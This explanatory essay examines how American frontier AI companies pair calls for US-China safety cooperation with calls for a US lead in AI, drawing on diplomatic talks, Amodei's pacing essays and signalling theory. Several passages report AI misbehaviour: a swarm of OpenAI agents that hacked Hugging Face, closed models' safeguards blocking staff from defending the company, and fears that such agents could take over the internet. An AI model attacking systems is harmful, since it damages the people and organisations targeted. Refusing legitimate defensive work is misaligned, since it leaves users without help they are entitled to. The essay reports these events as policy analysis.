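# AI developers that call for international safety cooperation while urging the United States to win the AI race

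## The two messages and the audiences that hear them

Several of the American companies that train the most capable AI models publicly say they want the United States to cooperate with China on AI safety and to stay ahead of China in AI. The Associated Press reported both positions in September 2026 in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), which ABC News ran. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have both called for cooperation with China to manage safety. Both have also said that the United States has a national security imperative to protect its lead, and both restrict access to their products in China.

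Companies like these, along with Google and Meta, are *frontier developers*, meaning they train the most capable models themselves. A *cooperation message* is a statement in support of safety talks, shared limits or common institutions that include China. The definition specifies China because a call for "international" AI safety can cover only the United States and its allies. A *leadership message* is a call for the United States, or democracies generally, to stay ahead of China in AI.

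For a cooperation message, take the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, where China holds a permanent seat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the council that no company or nation could manage AI alone. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, he proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, asked for fast, shared reporting of AI incidents. (Not every frontier developer agrees: Roytburg counts Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who are not behind the two men.)

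About ten days earlier, Amodei had delivered a leadership message in an essay that also called for a slowdown in AI development. He argued that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales.

### What each audience can give or withhold

The US government has the most to offer an American AI company. It decides which chips may go to China, buys AI for its agencies and armed forces, and can regulate the industry or leave it alone. President Trump has argued that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States, and has said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins". Whatever it believes, a company that wants his administration to listen therefore has a reason to talk about American leadership in AI.

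The Chinese government is in nearly the opposite position. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access in China, so it has little business to offer them or take away. But it controls whether Chinese developers accept any limits, whether anyone outside China learns the results of Chinese safety tests, and whether Chinese officials attend talks. Every proposal for worldwide limits requires China's cooperation on all three, which no American company can supply.

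Other governments can open or close their markets and choose whose rules to join, and China is competing for them. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others. Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip restrictions, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, told the council that OpenAI's models had hacked his company over the summer. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend it, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they fought off the attack with an open Chinese model.

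Delangue's complaint suggests that the cooperation message, like the leadership message, may be self-interested. Anthropic and OpenAI propose a safety regime with extensive testing and verification, which, as Roytburg points out, a few rich companies can most easily satisfy. A suspicious listener can find a commercial motive behind either message, so motive alone does not show which one is the company's real position.

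Investors supply the money and want assurance that slowing down for safety will not give the market to a competitor. Employees can leave, organise or sign open letters. The public buys the products, votes, and decides how many data centres to accept nearby. These groups can read the same newspapers, so a message a company writes for one soon reaches the others.

### Why the Chinese government is the hard case

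*Export controls* are US limits on selling advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. American officials defend them as a safety measure. A Chinese official may see an attempt to keep China weak, and the obvious response is to build a domestic chip industry, which gives Washington something new to worry about. International relations scholars have a name for this pattern. A *security dilemma* is a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe. There are signs of it here. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. (He also thought it was many years behind.)

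A second dispute concerns *model distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it cheaply gains some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling another developer's model is contentious. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, ABC News reported, and China has responded with an accusation of monopoly. The dispute also makes the purpose of a company's access restrictions harder to judge, because blocking users in China may protect both national security and the company's product from imitators.

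*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A single company can do this. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would again. But a company or country that slows alone gives its competitors time to catch up, which is why Amodei wrote that global pacing would need Chinese cooperation.

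Chinese leaders would presumably want to know what the United States meant to do with the time. Persuading them would take *reassurance*, which means convincing a rival that one does not intend to exploit or attack it. This is difficult between any two great powers, and harder when the people asking for restraint also want to keep the rival short of chips.

One way out is to seek something less than trust. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that trust between the two governments is unrealistic at present and also unnecessary. He worries that if neither side knows what testing the other does, leaders on both sides will assume that the other has abandoned safety in a reckless race. Talks can correct this even without trust, because a few hours of technical conversation tend to show whether the other delegation has thought seriously about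 a given risk. Each side gains confidence in the other's understanding, which is much weaker than confidence in its intentions.

This seems right, but Sheehan attaches a condition that may not hold. He insists that the talks must not become a bargain in which China offers safety measures in return for looser chip controls, and he would walk away if that were all Chinese officials wanted. Yet according to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September.

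### Official contact between the two governments, to December 2026

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. At Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former US officials favoured the idea partly for what Washington would learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Gathering such information is a legitimate reason to hold talks, but it is not quite the same as wanting to cooperate.

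The first session took place around 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the talks on the 21st, and China's commerce ministry confirmed them three days later. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which is how it could be a "first" despite the earlier talks in Geneva. The AI talks therefore began inside a trade negotiation, close to the bargaining that Sheehan wanted to keep out. Bessent, who had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week, said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

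Trump's public line was different. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, with Xi already in the country, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening, Washington time, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government released its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both versions include a standing dialogue on risks and benefits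 and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, which the press soon likened to the nuclear hotline. Their wording differs slightly. The American text schedules the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the Chinese text "in" November. The American text also uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. US officials said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version kept "AI".

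Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2 October 2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed.

Chinese officials continued to endorse the talks. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave the most detail on what the next round might cover. It said that the September session had been short of time and had left specifics for November. It suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which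 incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so. It also supported giving more countries a voice.

It is unclear whether the November round met. Around 10 November, Bessent said that a new round of dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions and that the two governments were setting up a direct line for warnings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described only technical-level conversations, with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming and noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

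Trump returned to the issue after his October rejection when he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions, including on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. In public, both leaders repeated their September positions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi asked for human control. But the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Some reports went further, including News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which said Trump wanted joint work on safety rules, but News Made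 Clear is a news aggregator and Bessent's account is firmer. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In early December 2026, the two governments have an agreement to talk, one confirmed session, a warning channel with no known staff, and a spoken understanding about military AI. None of these limits what anyone may build. Amodei's proposals at the Security Council, which include verification and a global alert system, go well beyond them.

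The US government also sends both messages. In his November interview, Bessent described the agreement with China, then said that American AI labs must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement and the lead had nothing to do with each other. This makes it harder for a Chinese official to interpret the companies' statements, because a company that calls for both cooperation and American leadership may be expressing its own considered view or following Washington.

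### Sincerity, consistency and belief

Altman's statement that OpenAI has slowed down before and would do so again raises the questions of whether he meant it, whether it fits with what OpenAI says and lobbies for elsewhere, and whether an official in Beijing, who cannot see inside the company, has any reason to believe it.

People often confuse whether a company is sincere, whether its statements are consistent, and whether others should believe it, but the answers can differ. A sincere executive may not be believed because nobody can check what he says. There may be good reason to believe even a cynical executive if his company has committed itself so thoroughly that his private opinions no longer matter. Two statements can also be consistent and both false. Outsiders mostly can't judge sincerity, because they have no access to what executives privately think. They can test consistency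 by comparing what a company has told different people, and they can judge whether to believe it from what it has done and what it would lose by going back on its word. A rival government has to make that last judgement anyway, since it must decide how to respond.

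## Whether calling for cooperation and calling for a US lead contradict each other

Anthropic is a good test case because it makes both calls in the same documents. In *ChinaTalk*, Schneider (2025) asked Amodei, its chief executive, how his earlier worries about an AI race fit with his support for export controls. Amodei replied that the two "aren't really opposed". He said that if the United States and China were level at every stage, the technology's great economic and military value would give both good reason to keep pushing ahead, and almost nothing would hold either of them back.

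Whether that answer works depends on how he means the two messages to fit together. There are at least four possibilities.

### Contradiction, sequence, condition and hedge

Two messages contradict each other if no policy could satisfy both. Anthropic would contradict itself if it wanted China to have models as capable as America's and also wanted America's to be better, but it does not ask for the first. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons and a hotline between the two countries are both compatible with either country being ahead. A shared limit on capabilities is harder to combine with an American lead, because either China would have to agree to stay behind or the United States would have to let it catch up. The charge of contradiction therefore gets stronger as the proposed cooperation gets more ambitious.

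In a *sequence*, the United States gets ahead first and negotiates later. The two calls are consistent if the negotiations eventually happen, so anyone who proposes this should be able to say how large a lead would be enough to start them.

If cooperation is subject to a *condition*, the speaker will cooperate whenever each side can check that the other is complying, and will compete until then. A speaker who means this has a reason to work on ways to check compliance.

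A speaker who is *hedging* hopes for an agreement but builds up strength in case there isn't one, much as a homeowner can install smoke alarms and still buy fire insurance.

These three positions differ greatly in what China would get in return for restraint. Under a sequence, it gets nothing until the United States is far enough ahead. Under a condition, the United States also shows restraint as soon as the checks work. A hedge may allow some agreements, but the chip restrictions would probably stay in place as insurance. A company can move among the three without contradicting itself, but a Chinese official would still not know what China would get in return for restraint.

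### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wanted companies to keep training models but to improve capabilities more slowly and spend the time on safety. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

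His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to do this whether or not anyone else did. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

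Amodei lists China last, but says the steps need not be taken strictly in order. He seems to have arranged them by how many parties must agree, from Anthropic alone to the whole world. He treats American leadership as something the whole plan must preserve, rather than as one of the steps. He promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time without the United States losing its lead.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and reports that he also said global pacing will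 require China's cooperation.

Another argument connecting the two messages is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because China could pull ahead if they slowed by more. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) attributes this argument to Amodei. On this view, a person who wants American companies to be more careful should also want China to be further behind.

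Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead, and safety talks could help with only the first. He expects Chinese developers to run alignment risks (the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend) that American companies are working to prevent. He also fears that even if China avoided those risks, it could use its AI systems to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. No safety agreement would remove the second fear, because that fear is about who holds power.

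Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that "lead" is too vague a term for an argument that depends on it so heavily. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots or better factories, and a high benchmark score doesn't mean a country can build drones. He also finds it odd that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will obey its government. This is easy enough to explain, since a person can fear both outcomes without knowing which will happen. The vagueness is a more serious problem, because without a way to measure the lead, nobody can say how much the United States could safely slow down.

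### How Anthropic's position developed

The idea of using a lead to persuade others to cooperate is older than the call to slow down. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies keep chips from its adversaries and gain a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries found it better to stop competing. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece he wrote with former White House official Matt Pottinger, urged the incoming administration to use strong export controls. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He added that AI companies have a responsibility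 to put America's national security first.

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) recalls that in January 2026 Amodei still considered slowing AI fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. Puel describes Amodei's September essay as a reversal. This is partly true, but the January essay had already allowed for a slight slowing, because denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to develop AI more carefully, and by September Amodei had turned this exception into a policy.

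Anthropic's position paper *2028* (May 2026) comes closest to setting out a sequence in which the United States first secures a lead and then cooperates. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts but says that the prospects are best when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. It wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which together might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The paper does not specify when the United States would be far enough ahead to change course. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because a race has a finish line, and instead describes an ongoing contest. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028.

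A month later, the position looked more like a hedge against cooperation failing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and make staying out increasingly unattractive. Ideally the whole world would join, but he argued that if it didn't, the coalition would still leave democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed out. He compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

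In November, Amodei (2026) restated his third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he applauded the White House for setting up the incident hotline with China and encouraging further cooperation. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that pausing AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable.

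*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December, Anthropic's CEO said he would support a pause in frontier AI development if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This position is hard to reconcile with the November essay, unless his main objection to a pause was always that China would not join.

None of these texts contradicts itself, but a reader in Beijing would struggle to learn from them what, if anything, would end the chip restrictions. In the November summary, Amodei presents coordination and export controls together, without offering one in exchange for the other.

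### The case for consistency, premise by premise

Anthropic's writings suggest an argument that a lead makes cooperation more likely. It has four premises:

1. A lead over China gives American developers time to be careful.
2. The lead also gives the United States bargaining power.
3. A weaker China will accept limits that both sides can verify.
4. The United States, still ahead, will honour those limits.

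By Amodei's rule, if American models are eight months ahead, American companies can spend up to eight months on extra safety work before China catches up, and none if the two countries are level. In May, Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months". Amodei would like to spend a year or two on that work, which would require a longer lead. This explains why someone who wants to slow down also wants tighter chip controls to extend the lead.

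A US lead over China makes people safer only if someone uses it to slow down. American developers also race one another, and a lead over China doesn't reduce that pressure. Amodei concedes that when a company gets ahead, it also speeds up the field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Amodei replies that developers in democracies should coordinate, and in November he proposed legislation with speed limits on recursive self-improvement. This is a fair reply, but it means that the safety comes from American regulation, and the lead only lets the United States regulate without falling behind China. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, were not hopeful about that regulation because Trump had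 shown no interest in pacing and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

Amodei's case is stronger if Anthropic is right that Chinese companies stay close by distilling American models. They would then have less to copy if American progress slowed, so the United States could slow down by somewhat more than its lead. How much more depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is disputed.

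The bargaining premise fits badly with the first one, because the United States cannot use up its lead on safety work and still bargain with it. After eight months of extra safety work, it would enter negotiations level with China. The obvious answer is that chip controls keep rebuilding the lead as American companies use it up. That would explain Amodei's reluctance to trade the controls away, but it would also rule out the most valuable concession the United States could offer. Anthropic expects a lead to provide "significant leverage" over Beijing, but leverage usually depends on being prepared to give something or to stop doing something. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power.

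Washington has not been saving its leverage for a safety agreement either. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*, a critique of the Trump administration's technology policy, describes the administration as auctioning access to the highest bidder. China may not want American chips, though. A column in The Washington Times noted in May that the administration had in January lifted its ban on selling H200 chips to China, but the commerce secretary had testified that no sales were final and that China's own policy was an impediment.

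The leverage may still have value. Xi asked for looser chip controls in September, and Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese AI companies who name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint. China may want the restrictions lifted but not want to depend on the particular chips that Washington agrees to sell. As of 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as caught between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, with a middle path the more likely result. A middle path could be the worst of the three for Amodei's argument if sales erode the US lead without securing any safety commitments in return.

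The argument's weakest premise is that a weaker China will accept verified limits. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion writer describes reminding a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken over a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. This is one anecdote, but the logic is sound, because a limit that keeps both countries where they are also keeps the weaker one in second place.

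Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. They therefore think the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, to get a deal under which both countries pace. As their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", indicates, they want the United States to be able to throttle China so that it can give up that ability in exchange for the deal. Amodei, by contrast, wants to hold China back because the resulting lead would give the United States room to be cautious.

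Their version is more coherent as a bargaining position, since China would get something for agreeing. It also requires more of the United States, which would have to accept that China might catch up. Amodei's military argument rules that out, or nearly does. A threat to throttle is also risky, because China could respond by hurrying to make itself immune.

The premise is easier to defend if the agreements sought are more modest. The Center for American Progress argued before the September talks that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. China has its own reasons to avoid an AI disaster, and many useful agreements, such as those on reporting incidents, would not lock any country into its current place in the race. Singer, in his exchange with Leicht, thinks Beijing's rejection of pacing may soften as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.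 So a weaker China might well accept some limits, but it is uncertain whether both sides could verify them. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification nascent and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

The remaining premise is that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. Anthropic cannot promise this, since only the government could sign or break one. The company's own account of success gives a Chinese negotiator further reason for doubt. In the favourable scenario of *2028*, American strength attracts allies, who add to that strength, and the lead compounds. Nobody in Washington has a reason to stop at any stage. A country that is ahead and pulling away also has less to lose by breaking an agreement than one that needs it.

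Amodei could answer that the United States would be protecting itself, because an uncontrolled AI system would endanger Americans as much as anyone. He could add that inspections would expose American cheating as well as Chinese. Both points have some force, but the first would persuade only a government that shares Amodei's view of the danger, and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that his administration does not.

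### The security-dilemma criticism

Besides accepting or refusing American terms, the two responses considered so far, China can react to the attempt to get ahead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of Amodei's January essay, objects that he never discusses the security dilemma. It argues that by stressing hostility to China over cooperation, he makes an arms race more likely and helps create the danger he wants to avoid. Bauschard adds a more alarming possibility from a 2025 report by FP Analytics. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to a decisive advantage, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late, and a larger lead would increase the pressure to act.

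Amodei could reasonably answer that the rivalry with China is not a security dilemma in the strict sense, which requires states that only want to be safe. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for repression at home and domination abroad, and if he is right, American restraint would not ease the rivalry. But the more certain one is that the Chinese government is bent on domination, the less sense it makes to expect it to honour limits on the technology most useful for dominating. Amodei's position requires a Chinese government dangerous enough to justify the chip controls and prudent enough to keep a bargain. Such governments do exist, but dealing with one would take more than American strength. The United States would also have to persuade China that restraint will not leave it at America's mercy, and the chip controls make that harder.

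### The same essay from a Chinese chief executive

Suppose the positions were reversed, and China made the best AI chips and had the most capable models. The head of its leading AI company, whose systems the Chinese government uses, publishes a long essay. He writes that progress has become dangerously fast and that his company will let outside evaluators in. He wants developers in China and friendly countries to agree on a slower pace, but only as slow as their lead over the Americans allows. He argues that an American lead would be a grave danger to China and the world, because the United States could use AI-driven drones to dominate other countries. He therefore wants Beijing to sell the Americans no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, stop them smuggling any, and cut off their use of data centres abroad. He adds that setting a global pace will eventually require cooperation with the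 United States.

Few people in Washington would call this essay contradictory. They would more likely see a single policy of keeping America behind, presented as a safety argument. Beijing could impose the chip ban the next morning, while cooperation would come at some unspecified time and depend on inspections that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Some American officials would want to hear more about the evaluators, and a few might suggest accepting a hotline, but it is hard to imagine any of them recommending that American companies slow down.

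The comparison is somewhat unfair to Amodei. Anthropic describes Chinese AI companies as under the Communist Party's jurisdiction and control, so American officials would assume that the party had approved the imaginary essay. Amodei published his essay while Trump was playing down calls to slow AI, and after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Chinese officials therefore have less reason to treat it as government policy than American officials would have with the imaginary one. Amodei would also say that the two governments differ, and that a lead is safer with one that voters can remove.

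Many readers will agree with him about that, but the essay also has to persuade those who don't, including China's leaders. They are very unlikely to accept that their own system is the reason they must stay behind. If the positions were reversed, American officials would not accept it either, and would probably first ask how soon the United States could make its own chips.

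## What makes a company's statement believable to a rival government

American officials would discount the imaginary Chinese executive's talk of future cooperation partly because he gave up nothing by writing it. They would take more interest in his evaluators, since letting outsiders in is awkward for a company with something to hide. Economists and political scientists have worked out in some detail when such discounting is reasonable. Most of their theory is about governments, so parts of it need adjusting for companies.

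### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and commits them to nothing. It can still be informative. Two friends arranging to meet for lunch will believe each other about the restaurant, because neither gains by lying. Cheap talk is harder to believe when the speaker and the listener want different things.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. The truth is a point on a scale, but once each side allows for the other's motives, the sender in effect reports only which range it falls in. Suppose a company's willingness to accept limits runs from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely beforehand, and the company always wants Beijing to think it one point more willing than it is. Beijing would ignore an exact number because it would expect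 the company to inflate it. In the standard version of the model, the company can convey at most whether its willingness is above or below 3. Beijing then takes "low" to mean about 1.5 and "high" to mean about 6.5. A company at 2 wants Beijing to think it is at 3, and since 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is, it has no reason to lie.

If the company instead wants to seem at least two and a half points more willing than it is, Beijing can learn nothing from its statements and should disregard them. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that signalling is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

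A frontier developer that would never accept a shared limit probably still gains from sounding as if it might, because employees and regulators like to hear it. Altman's statement to the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down again is cheap talk, because nothing he told the council obliges OpenAI to do it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* made a similar complaint in June 2026, comparing both companies' warnings with their latest launches and their plans to sell shares.

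Talk about several issues at once is a partial exception. Trager (2011), in *Multidimensional Diplomacy*, describes models in which costless statements inform a listener when several issues are on the table, although the same listener would learn nothing if there were only one. The intuition is that a speaker who cannot ask for everything has to choose what to ask for first. A lobbyist who gets twenty minutes with a senator and spends eighteen of them on chip controls has revealed something about his company's priorities, even though every sentence was free. (Beijing would learn more from this if it could sit in on the meeting.)

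### Sunk costs and tied hands

A *costly signal* is an act or promise that a speaker with other intentions would lose too much by copying. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can send one. He can *sink costs* by accepting a loss now, whatever happens later, as when he mobilises troops. Or he can *tie his hands* by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, usually because voters would punish him. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, a result that fits real cases poorly.

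Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a possible example of a sunk cost. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for a model that it had decided not to release to the public, because the model was too good at hacking. It offered Mythos only to selected technology partners. The company cannot recover the sales it gave up in the meantime, though it didn't give them up for long, since it put a model of the same class on general sale in June, with safeguards. (Its quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude may have cost it more. The Defense Department cut commercial ties, as Drew (2026), in *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD*, reported.)

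Even if the sacrifice was large, it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept the same limits as Chinese companies, which is what a Chinese official wants to know. It suggests that Anthropic will forgo some revenue over a danger it takes seriously, but the official might mainly notice that an American company had built a powerful hacking tool and chosen who could use it.

The obvious example of tied hands is Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reported that the new policy in effect lets Anthropic release models it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. A spokeswoman told Time that policy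 had shifted towards competitiveness and growth while safety had gained little traction in Washington. The company said it remained committed to industry-leading standards. But the promise never bound Anthropic very tightly, because Anthropic had written it and could rewrite it.

A promise to a government might bind a company more firmly. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House and intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A company that breaks one now would face an administration with quite different priorities.

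A single act can also sink costs and tie hands at once, as the political scientist Slantchev argues military moves do. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September could work the same way. Anthropic would bear the disruption from the start, and removing them later would embarrass it publicly. Embedding evaluators is therefore one of the better signals a company can send, provided that the evaluators can tell outsiders what they find.

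### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished *signals*, which a sender issues for others to read, from *indices*, which observers trust because they seem tied to what the sender really is or wants and would be hard to fake. For example, a poker player's confident remark is a signal, while his trembling hands are an index.

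A company's release schedule is a fair index. The company launches models to win customers, and it could hardly keep up a misleading schedule for years to impress foreign officials. How it divides its computing power between safety research and making models more capable would be a better index, but outsiders can seldom see this.

An index loses its value once the company knows people are watching it. If Chinese analysts started counting a company's safety researchers, the company could hire some for show. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), an early application of signalling theory to AI companies, evaluates signals by how hard they are to fake and how their meaning changes as people learn to game them.

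System cards do only moderately well on the first test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal testing setup or on very large computing budgets. Simula found similar practices across the industry and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google on some points. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that voluntary disclosures earn only limited trust because nobody verifies them, and proposes independent certification.

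### Reassurance

The leaders Fearon describes are mostly trying to look resolute. A state that wants to reassure a rival has to look harmless, which is harder in one respect, because holding back may leave it exposed. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) showed that costly signals can still reassure a rival if trustworthy players will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

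Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. If both defect, each gets 0, and a player who cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are reversed, so he always does better by defecting. In a single round, a benign player should therefore cooperate only if he thinks the other player is more likely than not to be benign.

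Kydd's solution is to play the game twice, usually with lower stakes the first time. The first-round stakes must be high enough that a hostile player would rather take his winnings immediately than pretend to be friendly, but low enough that a benign player can risk being wrong. Kydd showed that such stakes exist however little the players trust each other.

The range may be very narrow, though. With the payoffs above, if each player gives the other a 30% chance of being benign, the first round can be worth anywhere from 60% to 150% of the second. If each gives the other a 10% chance, the first round has to be worth between 20% and 25% of the second, and diplomats can't measure stakes that precisely.

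Amodei's Security Council proposal would start with small agreements and build up to verification. His example of a first step, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, may be too small to reassure anyone. A government that wants to dominate its rivals could sign it and lose nothing, so a signature would reveal little about its intentions. An American and a Chinese developer would learn more about each other's intentions by exchanging detailed safety test results, because a company seeking only an advantage would prefer to receive such results and send none.

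### Applying the theory to AI companies

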